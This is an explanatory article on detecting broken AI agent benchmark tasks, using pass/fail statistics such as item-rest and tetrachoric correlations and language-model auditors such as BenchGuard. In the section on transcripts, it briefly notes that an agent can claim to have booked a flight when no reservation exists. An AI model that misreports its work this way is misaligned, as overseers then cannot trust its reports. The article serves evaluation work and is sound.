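# Finding broken agent tasks from run statistics and automated transcript review

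## How agent tasks are graded and how they break

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or search the web over many steps. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are collections of automatically graded tasks. Companies publish the scores when they release a model, and OpenAI also uses them in decisions about deployment and safety, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

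Some of these tasks are broken, meaning their results do not show whether the agent has the ability being tested. A broken task may be impossible to solve as written, or its grader may accept wrong work. There are soon too many tasks and records of attempts for a competent person to read them all. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times each on 6,627 tasks, producing roughly 300,000 records. Evaluators therefore look at the pattern of passes and failures across models, or have a language model read the task files and the records and point out what looks wrong.

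### One task from start to finish

An agent task consists of an instruction, a working environment and a grader. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task to a timed exam and adds two components: a reference solution known to be correct, and limits on time, memory and processors. In practice, a task is a folder of files. Harbor, a software library for running agent tasks, keeps the instruction in a text file and puts the recipe for building the environment, the reference solution and the test script in separate subfolders.

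A task from SWE-bench Verified shows how these parts work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks from open-source Python projects, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since stopped using. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers later resolved, so a human-written fix and tests already exist. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one of these tasks in detail.

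The instruction is the text of the issue. A user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, complains that its diagram generator ignores type hints, which are annotations that declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user includes a three-line example and the desired output. The environment is a container, an isolated and disposable computer system, with the project's code as it stood before the fix. The agent reads the code, edits it, may run its own checks, and stops when it considers the job done or reaches a limit.

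The grader then runs tests that the agent has never seen, in two groups that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* calls fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and are meant to catch changes that break something else. The agent passes the task only if every test in both groups passes.

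The developer who wrote the original fix put part of it into a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the name appears nowhere in the issue. An agent that solves the user's problem but gives the function a different name fails because the tests hit an import error.

Other benchmarks may instead use a test script that inspects the files or database the agent leaves, compares an answer with a key, or has a language model judge the work. All of these are graders. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task (many papers say "trial" or "rollout"). Because a model's behaviour varies between attempts, evaluators usually do several runs. A task's solve rate is the share of its runs that the grader passes, so 3 passes in 10 runs is a solve rate of 30%.

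Each run leaves a transcript, which some papers call a trajectory or trace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of the attempt, including the model's output and reasoning, its tool calls and the intermediate results. Meridian Labs' *Transcripts*, a documentation page for the analysis program Inspect Scout, lists further fields, including the score, the time and amount of text the run used, and any error or limit that ended it. These details matter because a failing score can have causes unrelated to the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives bugs and refusals as examples.

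A transcript is limited evidence, though. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The hidden tests and the reference solution are also in the task's files, not the transcript. Someone with only the transcript may see sensible work that was graded as a fail, and have no way to tell whether the work or the grade is wrong.

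### False failures and false passes

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes a revised coding benchmark, defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A task can fall short of this standard by failing a correct solution or passing an incorrect one.

A **false failure** is a run that fails even though the agent's work is correct, or that fails because of the environment or the instruction. Suppose the instruction is to save the names of a firm's ten largest customers to a file. An agent saves the right ten names, largest customer first. The test compares the file line by line with an alphabetical list, so the run fails.

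A **false pass** is wrong, incomplete or guessed work that the grader marks as a pass. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the first leap year after any given year, and the only test checks that it returns 2028 for 2025. A function that returns 2028 for every input would pass.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, uses both "false negative" and "false failure" for correct results that its graders rejected. "False negative" is ambiguous in a search for broken tasks, because it could also mean a broken task that the search missed.

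False failures lower scores and false passes raise them, but not equally for every agent. A test that rejects correct work lowers the scores only of agents that can do the work, while a test that accepts incomplete work raises the scores of agents that submit incomplete work. A benchmark with both faults can make a strong and a weak agent look closer than they are while barely changing the average score.

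Repeating the runs does not necessarily reveal such faults, since a grader can be consistently wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a grader that checks answers to "What is the capital of France?" only for the word "Paris". The reply "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" passes every time.

A related problem is contamination, in which a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training. The model's work may be entirely correct, but the pass is not evidence of ability. Contamination can also hide a broken task. For example, a model that remembers the original pylint fix might pass by supplying a function called `get_annotation` without being told to.

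### Where the fault sits

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) sorts defects by the part of the task that contains them: instruction, environment, evaluation script or reference solution. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating tasks automatically, uses the same four categories under slightly different names. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) uses three, because it counts a wrong reference answer as an evaluation fault.

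| Place | What goes wrong | Example | Usual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | It omits or contradicts something the tests check, or gives the solution away | The test accepts an application's name only without its ".app" ending, a rule missing from the instruction (a case from Dan and colleagues) | False failure; a leaked solution makes the task too easy |
| Environment | Software, data, network access, memory or time is missing | Simulated events that the grader waits for never occur, so the run times out (a case from Shi and colleagues) | False failure |
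| Grader | The tests are too strict, too lax or aimed at the wrong thing | Tests of a new data cache cover only its error cases, so a cache that stores nothing passes (a case from Dan and colleagues) | Either |
| Reference answer | The supposedly correct solution or value is wrong | The answer key contains a wrong number | Either: the right number fails and the wrong one passes |

The boundaries between the rows are partly a matter of convention, so two audits can classify the same defect differently. In one task that Tu and colleagues examined, the instruction names the data file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, while the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Either the instruction or the solution could be corrected. In such cases, Tu and colleagues assign the defect to the instruction. They reason that reference programs usually come from existing code and are fairly complete, whereas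 task writers tend to leave their own assumptions out of the instruction.

A task that was sound on release can break later because a software package is updated or a website changes, which Buchanan and colleagues call task drift. A tight resource limit may be part of the challenge, but Buchanan and colleagues say it should still allow both a known-correct solution and the grader to run reliably.

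Task authors can catch some faults before any agent attempts the task. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, requires two trial runs. Every test must pass when the reference solution is run and fail when nothing is done, which guards against tasks that an idle agent would pass. These checks take little effort and are worth having, but the pylint task would pass both because its tests pass with the original fix and fail on the untouched code. *LegoEnv* (2026), which deals with automatically built environments, explains that a successful reference solution proves only that the goal is reachable, because the solution may contain hidden constants that the agent cannot discover.

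### Precision and recall

A flag marks a task or transcript for closer review but doesn't establish that anything is broken. **Precision** is the share of flags that turn out to be real defects. **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of broken tasks that a method flags.

Take a benchmark of 500 tasks, 50 of them broken. A method flags 80 tasks, and 40 of those flags are correct.

- Precision = 40 / 80 = 50%
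- Recall = 40 / 50 = 80%

Half of the reviewers' work goes into sound tasks, and 10 broken tasks go unnoticed. This is still much better than choosing 80 tasks at random, which would include only about 8 broken ones. If the reviewers confirm and remove the 40 broken tasks, the benchmark shrinks to 460 tasks, of which about 2% are broken, down from 10%.

Precision and recall are only informative together. If a method flags all 500 tasks, its recall is 100%, but its precision is 10% and reviewers still have to read every task. Precision reaches 100% if the method flags only the most blatant case, but recall is then 2%. The right balance depends on how much time is wasted reviewing a good task compared with how much harm a bad task does if it stays in the benchmark.

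The example gives the number of broken tasks, but real evaluators do not know it, so they compare a method's flags with a reference list, such as the defects that experts found in an earlier audit. The list may be incomplete, so a flag that matches nothing on it may be a mistake or a new discovery. Tu and colleagues therefore describe the overlap between their findings and the known defects as agreement, not true precision. The automated method may also have helped to produce the list, as it did for Buchanan and colleagues, who say that their figures measure agreement in hindsight and not independent discovery.

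The definition of a match also matters, because an automated finding may point to the right task for the wrong reason. A root-cause match requires the finding to identify the same defect as the reference audit, not just the same task.

### From signal to repair

Triage means using easily collected signals to select tasks for review or to order them. Reviewers look more closely at the tasks these signals flag, then repair or remove the broken ones.

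The signal must be practical to compute for the whole benchmark. It may come from run statistics, such as a task that every model fails, or from a language model used as an auditor or with a scanner. An auditor inspects a task's files for defects, with or without transcripts. A scanner is a prompt that evaluators run over many transcripts to detect one kind of fault, such as a missing program.

Closer review takes more work per task and uses more evidence. When OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter first flagged tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. Investigator agents with access to the code then examined the flagged tasks. They could run tests and check whether a programmer would resolve an apparent gap in the instructions by looking at nearby files. A researcher made the final judgement. In parallel, five software engineers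 reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before reading the automated analysis.

Buchanan and colleagues have auditors choose from a short list of defect labels, partly adapted from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, an earlier set of rubrics for such reviews. Another agent reruns the reference solution, challenges the proposed label and checks whether the proposed repair fixes the cause or only the symptom. The agents can propose changes, but only the maintainers can make them. A review also needs an option for finding nothing wrong with the task. The diagnosis prompt in *LegoEnv* includes one, for cases where the environment is sound but the model failed to master it.

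Once reviewers have confirmed a defect, they can repair the task or drop it. In the work by Dan and colleagues, engineers could add a missing requirement to an instruction, but they did not change tests to match an instruction, and they discarded tasks with faulty tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the edited version from its text alone. Buchanan and colleagues also allow changes to tests and resource limits. Repair preserves the benchmark's coverage but may change a task's difficulty, while removal is simpler but shrinks the benchmark.

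There are three broad views of how much of the work of finding broken tasks can be left to run statistics and automated transcript review. One is that the record of passes and failures across models is already enough to identify most of the tasks worth checking. Another is that language models can read task files and transcripts well enough to find and explain most defects on their own. The third is that statistics and models provide leads, but people who know the subject must decide whether a task is broken. People who hold these views agree that statistics and models can guide where to look first, but disagree about how much human checking has to follow.

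## The case for finding bad tasks from pass and fail records

Exam boards use candidates' answers to check the exam as well as the candidates. They try out new questions on a large sample of people and calculate each question's discrimination, which measures how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. According to *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), a low value means the question separates them weakly, and a negative value means weak candidates do better on it than strong ones. A wrong answer key can cause a negative value, because candidates who know the subject lose the mark.

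Trying out exam questions on people is slow and expensive. Benchmark maintainers already get similar data, because every model they score passes or fails each task. Some researchers therefore treat models as exam candidates, use exam boards' statistics to find the tasks that look most suspect, and send those to reviewers. Nobody has to read a task file or transcript before then.

### The response matrix

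The analysis starts with a response matrix, a table with a row for each test taker, a column for each task, and a 1 (pass) or 0 (fail) in each cell. Adding up a row gives the test taker's total score, and averaging a column gives the task's solve rate.

With agents, each row is one combination of a model and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and working loop. If each agent attempts a task several times, evaluators can use either the majority result or every attempt. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried both on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and reached the same conclusions either way.

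A task with a 50% solve rate could be fairly hard or it could be broken. Knowing which agents passed helps distinguish the two.

### Why a sound task should agree with the total score

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of reporting a benchmark result as a single average. Treating that average as a complete summary assumes that the total score contains everything the results reveal about ability. The paper also assumes that, for an agent of a given ability, passing one task does not change the chance of passing another. These two assumptions lead to a prediction about every sound task.

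1. Suppose two records are identical except on tasks J and K. One has a pass on J and a fail on K, and the other has the reverse. The totals are equal, so the difference cannot be a clue to ability. Strong and weak agents must therefore produce the two records in the same ratio.
2. That ratio is the odds of passing J divided by the odds of passing K. If the odds on J are three times the odds on K for a weak agent, they are also three times as high for a strong one.
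3. The same is true of every pair of tasks, so tasks can differ only by a constant factor in their odds, which reflects their difficulty. Taking logarithms gives the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch: chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).
4. In this model, the chance of passing rises with ability on every task. Of any two agents, the abler one has the better chance on both J and K. Across all agents, passes on J and K therefore tend to go together, and their covariance cannot be negative.
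5. A task's covariance with the total score is its own variance plus its covariances with all the other tasks. The variance is positive and the covariances are not negative, so the task must correlate positively with the total.

For example, an agent of ability 1 has a 73% chance of passing a task of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of passing a task of difficulty 1. An agent of ability 0 has a 50% chance on the first task and a 27% chance on the second. For both agents, the odds of passing are about 2.7 times as high on the easier task as on the harder one.

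A clearly negative correlation therefore means that one of the argument's assumptions does not hold. The task may be broken, it may test a different ability from the other tasks, or there may be so few agents that the correlation arose by chance.

The Rasch model requires all tasks to separate strong and weak models equally sharply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this requirement and rejected it on all eight of its benchmarks. This does little harm to the prediction, because steps 4 and 5 only need the chance of passing to rise with ability on each task, even if it rises faster on some tasks than on others.

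### Item-total correlation, tetrachoric correlation and scalability

The **item-total correlation** is the Pearson correlation between agents' pass or fail results on one task and their total scores. The total includes the task itself, which raises the value slightly, so the item-rest correlation leaves that task out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses the item-rest correlation and treats a negative or near-zero value as a sign of a possible problem. One question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations that were near zero or negative, because some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on them.

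Suppose six agents attempt five tasks. Task E asks for a file of sales figures, and its test rejects any file with a header row, though the instruction doesn't mention this rule. Only the three strongest agents add a header.

| Agent | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
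| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with the rest | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.89 | |

On tasks A to D, the agents that passed E scored 2, 1 and 0, an average of 1. Those that failed E scored 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.667. The standard deviation of all six scores is 1.491. For a pass/fail task, the correlation is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the solve rate:

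(1 − 3.667) / 1.491 × 0.5 = −0.89

Tasks C and E have the same solve rate, 50%, so a list of solve rates would not distinguish them. Leaving E in the total would weaken its correlation to −0.78. In a benchmark of several hundred tasks, including a task in the total or leaving it out makes almost no difference.

The **tetrachoric correlation** compares two tasks at a time. It assumes that an agent passes a task when a hidden continuous score crosses a threshold, and estimates how strongly the two tasks' hidden scores correlate. The estimate uses the number of agents that passed both tasks, only the first, only the second, or neither. Truong and colleagues average a task's tetrachoric correlations with all the other tasks. This measure adjusts for solve rates, unlike the item-total correlation, whose largest possible value shrinks when nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails.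 But it assumes that the hidden scores follow a bell curve, and it becomes unstable if one of the four groups is empty, as is the case for every pair of tasks in the small table above.

The **scalability coefficient** adds up a task's covariances with all the other tasks and compares the sum with what chance would typically produce. With n agents, the version that Truong and colleagues use is:

Z = √(n − 1) × (sum of the covariances) / √(sum of the products of the variances)

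Each product is the task's variance times the variance of one other task. Z should not be negative for a sound task, but Task E has a Z of −3.3.

None of these statistics has a natural cut-off. A value near zero is weaker evidence than a negative one because, as *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes, even a correct question may separate models poorly if it is much too easy or too hard for them. Reviewers start with the lowest values and work up until they run out of time.

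### The test on nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues applied the method to results from HELM, a public leaderboard of language models. They ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation and had people check the worst 50 in each.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Who checked the flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (primary-school mathematics) | 90 | 997 | A psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment |
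| MMLU high school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two |
| ThaiExam (Thai school and investment exams) | 40 | 560 | A native Thai speaker |
| AIR-Bench (harmful requests) | 41 | 5,693 | One of the benchmark's authors |
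| OpenbookQA (common-sense science) | 91 | 500 | Reviewers using public reference sources |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | Reviewers using public reference sources |

In the best of the nine results, 42 of 50 flags (84%) were correct. Evaluators should not expect this on a new benchmark, because it is the highest result rather than the average. The figure measures precision, so it does not show what share of the broken tasks were flagged.

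The reviewers found ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults. In one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question wrote prices with two decimal places. Models that copied the question's notation were marked wrong. In a ThaiExam question, text-recognition software had probably misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options. An AIR-Bench prompt that tested for harmful stereotyping used mock-Australian slang to ask for a character who was a "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

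Such faults can badly distort a ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards.

To measure recall, Truong and colleagues needed a benchmark whose bad questions were already known. They used GSM8K because earlier work on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version, had identified 88 of the 997 questions as invalid. All three statistics found these questions faster than two simpler signals, the variance of the models' results and a standard measure of agreement called Fleiss' kappa. Many of the bad questions were near the top of the ranked list, and they became rarer further down. Each statistic missed some that another caught. Flagging only the questions that all three marked produced a list with a smaller share of valid questions, but it found fewer bad questions in the end than flagging every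 question that at least one marked.

The 88 labels are incomplete because they cover ambiguity and wrong keys but not grading faults. The psychologist used the flags to find 16 more invalid questions. A separate reading of the first 100 questions showed that about 30 were invalid as HELM graded them, nearly all because of the grader. So some flags that look wrong against the 88 labels are probably right. When OpenAI's o1 model was given each of the same 100 questions with its key and sample answers, it identified invalid questions with 98% precision. Truong and colleagues suggest using a language model for a first pass before experts review the questions.

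They also tested how much the result depends on the set of models. Precision in the first 50 flags rose, and varied less, as they added models. It also rose as they included more developers, larger models and newer releases. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including some large models, and updating the set every quarter. The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, so nearly all the cost comes from running the models.

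### New statistics in 2026

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, 2026) also assume that results on sound tasks should rise and fall together, but they don't assume a particular curve. For each pair of questions, they predict the result on one from the result on the other, using the best-fitting rule whose prediction never falls as the other result improves. They then calculate the share of the variation that the rule explains, add a plus or minus sign to show the direction of the relationship, and average over all pairs. The resulting measure, the signed isotonic R², also works with partial credit.

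They compared the statistics by how often each one ranks a randomly chosen bad question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random ordering would score 0.50.

| Statistic | MMLU high school mathematics | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
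| Scalability (Z) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The new statistic is clearly better on one benchmark and about level on the other two, so an evaluator with only an item-rest correlation loses little on those two. The comparison may also overstate how well this whole family of statistics works, because the labels come partly from the study by Truong and colleagues. In that study, experts on the five MMLU subjects read the 50 questions with the worst tetrachoric correlations, so a bad question not on that list would count as good here.

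The signed isotonic R² also remained stable in small samples of 50 models and 200 questions, where some more complicated methods can become unstable. Hardy and colleagues say that a bad score shows only that a question does not fit with the others. A reviewer still has to find out whether the answer key, the grader or the wording is at fault.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, worked on a larger scale, with 114 models and 20,986 items. Item response theory is the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model. Their version gives each item four numbers: its difficulty, how sharply it separates models, a floor for lucky guesses, and a ceiling, which is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the answer key. They fit each item twice, once with the ceiling at 100% and once at zero. If zero fits better, stronger models are less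 likely to match the key, and they flag the item.

Some of the benchmarks ask a model to pick the better of two responses. In one flagged item, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response that the answer key lists as better only restates the request in one sentence, while the other contains working code.

Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had the wrong label. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, made most of these judgements after being given arguments for both answers, and Land and Bikel also checked the strongest flags by hand. Of all 874 items on the list, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items off the list. Two much simpler methods came close to the 95% figure for the top 200. Counting how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the key gave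 91.5%, and looking for a low item-rest correlation gave 88%.

The same data can expose unusual models. One model, trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had flagged as wrong, against 38% for comparable models. Contamination or heavy tuning to these benchmarks could explain this.

### Few agents, and similar ones

All these tests used questions that a model answers in a single response. Agent results also seem to have the structure that the method needs, at least in coding. Ge and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to four coding benchmarks. The fitted model assigned a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 92% to 95% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a version with separate abilities for the language model and the scaffold scored 94% on results that were not used to fit it.

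*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. In a typical pair of leading agents, the higher-scoring agent solved 93.5% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved, compared with about 77% expected from their scores alone. A task that weak agents pass and strong agents fail should therefore stand out.

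Finding enough agents is harder. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of evaluating one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so 70 agents would cost roughly $25,000 to $35,000. Pooling results from different leaderboards is difficult because few agents appear on more than one. Even the large set of runs that Shi and colleagues collected would fill only 16 rows of a response matrix.

A rough calculation shows how using more agents reduces false alarms. Suppose a sound task has a true correlation of 0.3 with the rest of the benchmark. With 16 independent agents, it would show a negative correlation by chance about 13% of the time. A benchmark of 500 such tasks would therefore produce about 65 false alarms. With 70 agents, it would produce about three.

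Land and Bikel measured the effect by removing models from their set. Precision in the first 100 flags was 98% with 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. Even a small set is useful for finding the most blatant errors. However, they kept an even spread of ability among the remaining models each time, and they picked the 100 flags from about 20,000 items. An agent benchmark with a few hundred tasks has fewer blatant errors to find.

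A long leaderboard may also hold less information than its length suggests. Only 61 of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified name a single identifiable model, and those 61 cover only 30 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds. Agents that share a model are likely to share its weaknesses, so nine such submissions provide less information than nine independent ones. Land and Bikel dealt with this by leaving out models whose results were too similar to another's.

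Using only the best agents makes the problem worse. The tasks rank all 134 submissions very consistently, with a value of 0.994 out of 1 on a standard measure called KR-20, but this falls to 0.475 among the top ten. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) also found statistical ties between neighbouring agents on two other leaderboards. If the total score barely separates the agents, a task's correlation with it means little. Evaluators therefore need weak and middling agents in the matrix, even if they only care about the strong ones.

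### More than one ability

A sound task can have a negative correlation if the benchmark measures several abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of these, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses everything does very well on the first two and fails the third. Models' estimated abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with their abilities on the other two. Merging the three into one benchmark could therefore make many sound items look broken. Across all eight benchmarks, a single ability explained 47% of the variation between models, and three abilities explained 77%.

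*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, likewise found weak or negative correlations between capability tests and safety tests.

Testing several abilities is not enough to cause the problem. Truong and colleagues derived the covariance between two tasks that draw on different mixtures of skills. It stays positive as long as more of any skill never hurts performance on either task and agents that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others. These conditions reasonably describe many coding benchmarks, but they fail when one strength comes at the expense of another. For example, an agent that tests its work thoroughly may run out of time on a task with a deliberately tight limit, while a hasty agent finishes.

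Liu and colleagues found that which of two scaffolds performs better can depend on the model. A task's pass and fail record could therefore look odd because the task suits a particular scaffold.

If a benchmark clearly mixes topics or skills, Hardy and colleagues recommend calculating the statistics separately for each topic or group of skills. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system for building benchmarks for AI that acts in physical or simulated spaces, flags items on which stronger models do worse. It sends them for a review of their answers, scoring and wording, but keeps their scores in the results during the review.

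### Tasks that everyone passes or everyone fails

If we add a sixth task to the small table above and all six agents fail it, its column contains only zeros, so its variance is zero. Calculating a correlation then requires dividing by zero, and the covariances used in the scalability coefficient are all zero too. A task that every agent passes has the same problem. Fitting a Rasch model does not help, because the estimated difficulty goes to infinity unless the statistician adds an assumption to keep it finite.

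Researchers set such tasks aside. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them before fitting their models. *CWE-bench* (2026), which fits a Rasch model to 250 security tasks for agents, plots such tasks with a separate symbol.

On SWE-bench Verified, 32 of the 500 tasks have the same result for all 134 submissions. The weakest submission solved only two tasks, so at least 30 of the 32 are tasks that nobody solved. Among the top ten submissions, the number of tasks with the same result rises to 336, of which all ten passed 285 and all ten failed 51. As agents improve, these statistics cover fewer of a benchmark's tasks unless its maintainers keep older and weaker agents in the records.

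This is a serious gap, because the worst faults affect every agent. If a program is missing from the environment, or a hidden test requires a function name that no agent could guess, strong and weak agents fail alike. If a test accepts anything, all agents pass. The statistics work best on faults that hurt strong agents more than weak ones, such as a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects a more careful answer. A fault that occurs at random, such as an unreliable network connection, tends to move a correlation towards zero without making it negative.

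Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every general-purpose model gave the same answer. The models got most of these items right. On 27, they all disagreed with the key, and Land and Bikel read these by hand. They judged all 27 defective, 22 because the label was wrong and five because there was no single best answer. For items with a few fixed options, unanimous disagreement with the key was a very strong sign of a defect, even though the correlation statistics could not use it. An agent task that no agent solves is more ambiguous, since it may be sound but too hard for current agents.

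## The case for language models as auditors of tasks

Pass and fail records can show that a task behaves oddly but not why, and they don't help with a task that every agent fails. A language model can read the task itself, so it can check the task before any agent has attempted it and point to the line of code that looks wrong.

Some researchers argue that language models can now do most of the search for defects in tasks. They reason that an instruction, a reference solution and a test script may each look sensible alone, so defects tend to appear only when someone compares them. A model can read all three together and compare them line by line, usually for less than a dollar a task.

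### Why careful reviewers miss defects

ScienceAgentBench is a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. One task requires a ranked list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. The test script searches the list for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. The task whose instruction names the wrong heart-recording file comes from the same benchmark. Both tasks had passed several rounds of checks by the benchmark's creators and nine subject experts.

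Tu and colleagues attribute such oversights to solution fixation. Someone who has written a solution knows which file it reads and which samples it leaves out, and easily forgets that a reader of the instruction doesn't know this.

More hours of review do not necessarily help. According to the LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues still found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. In 57% of these, the instruction and the tests disagreed. For example, one task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction did not mention. Twelve of the 28 were cases of task drift, which begins only after release, so the reviewers are not to blame for those.

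### How BenchGuard audits a task

Tu and colleagues built an auditing program called BenchGuard. It gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the test script and a description of the environment, all in one prompt. Ordinary code checks for simple mechanical faults at the same time. The prompt takes the model through six phases:

1. The model works out from the instruction what the agent has to produce.
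2. It traces the reference solution line by line, checking that it uses the right data, method and output format.
3. It traces the test script, looking for checks that do not match the instruction, valid formats that the script would reject, and tolerances that are too tight or too loose.
4. It looks for gaps in the instruction. A gap counts only if the agent could not fill it by looking around. An agent can learn a column's name by opening the data file, but it cannot learn which statistical threshold the author had in mind.
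5. It checks for missing software, wrong file paths and inadequate resources.
6. It tidies up the findings. If one repair would remove two findings, they are the same defect, and the model reports it once. If a finding contains two faults that someone could repair separately, the model splits it.

In the drug task, phase 1 would establish that the output must be in SMILES, and phase 3 would expose the contradiction.

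Each finding cites the relevant lines, suggests a repair and is rated for severity and confidence. Severity runs from low, for a minor or rare problem, to critical, for a task that is impossible or fundamentally broken. Confidence is the model's own estimate that the defect is real. BenchGuard calls a finding "confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3, and drops anything lower. "Confirmed" is misleading, because no person has checked the finding at that stage. Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such findings are right.

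Evaluators can also include an agent's program for the task and its test results in the prompt. They tell the model to treat the program as one plausible reading of the instruction and not to assume it is correct.

### What BenchGuard found

The more informative test used BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. Five models audited all 50 tasks using only the files. A model's finding is an exact match if it identifies the root cause of an issue, and a partial match if it identifies the right area but misses the exact problem.

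| Auditor | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial | Findings on 50 tasks | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 (45.8%) | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (37.5%) | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 (50.0%) | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 (54.2%) | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 (33.3%) | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five pooled | 20 (83.3%) | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

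The best model found just over half of the issues the experts identified, and the five models together found most of them. The only issue that all five missed entirely was an ambiguous use of the phrase "frequency ratio".

A language model decided which findings matched which issues. Tu and colleagues checked every exact match by hand and found no errors. When they repeated the matching with two other models, the pooled result fell to 19 and 17 exact matches, so a fair range is 71% to 83%. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, a study of defects that benchmark authors had acknowledged, found that counting any flag on the right task, instead of only flags that identify the root cause, can overstate recall by up to 54 percentage points.

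The BIXBench test also covers a narrow range of faults. Of the 24 issues, 21 were incomplete instructions, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models find weak tests or broken environments. Tu and colleagues say the experts worked independently of BenchGuard, but Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, employs several members of the BenchGuard team.

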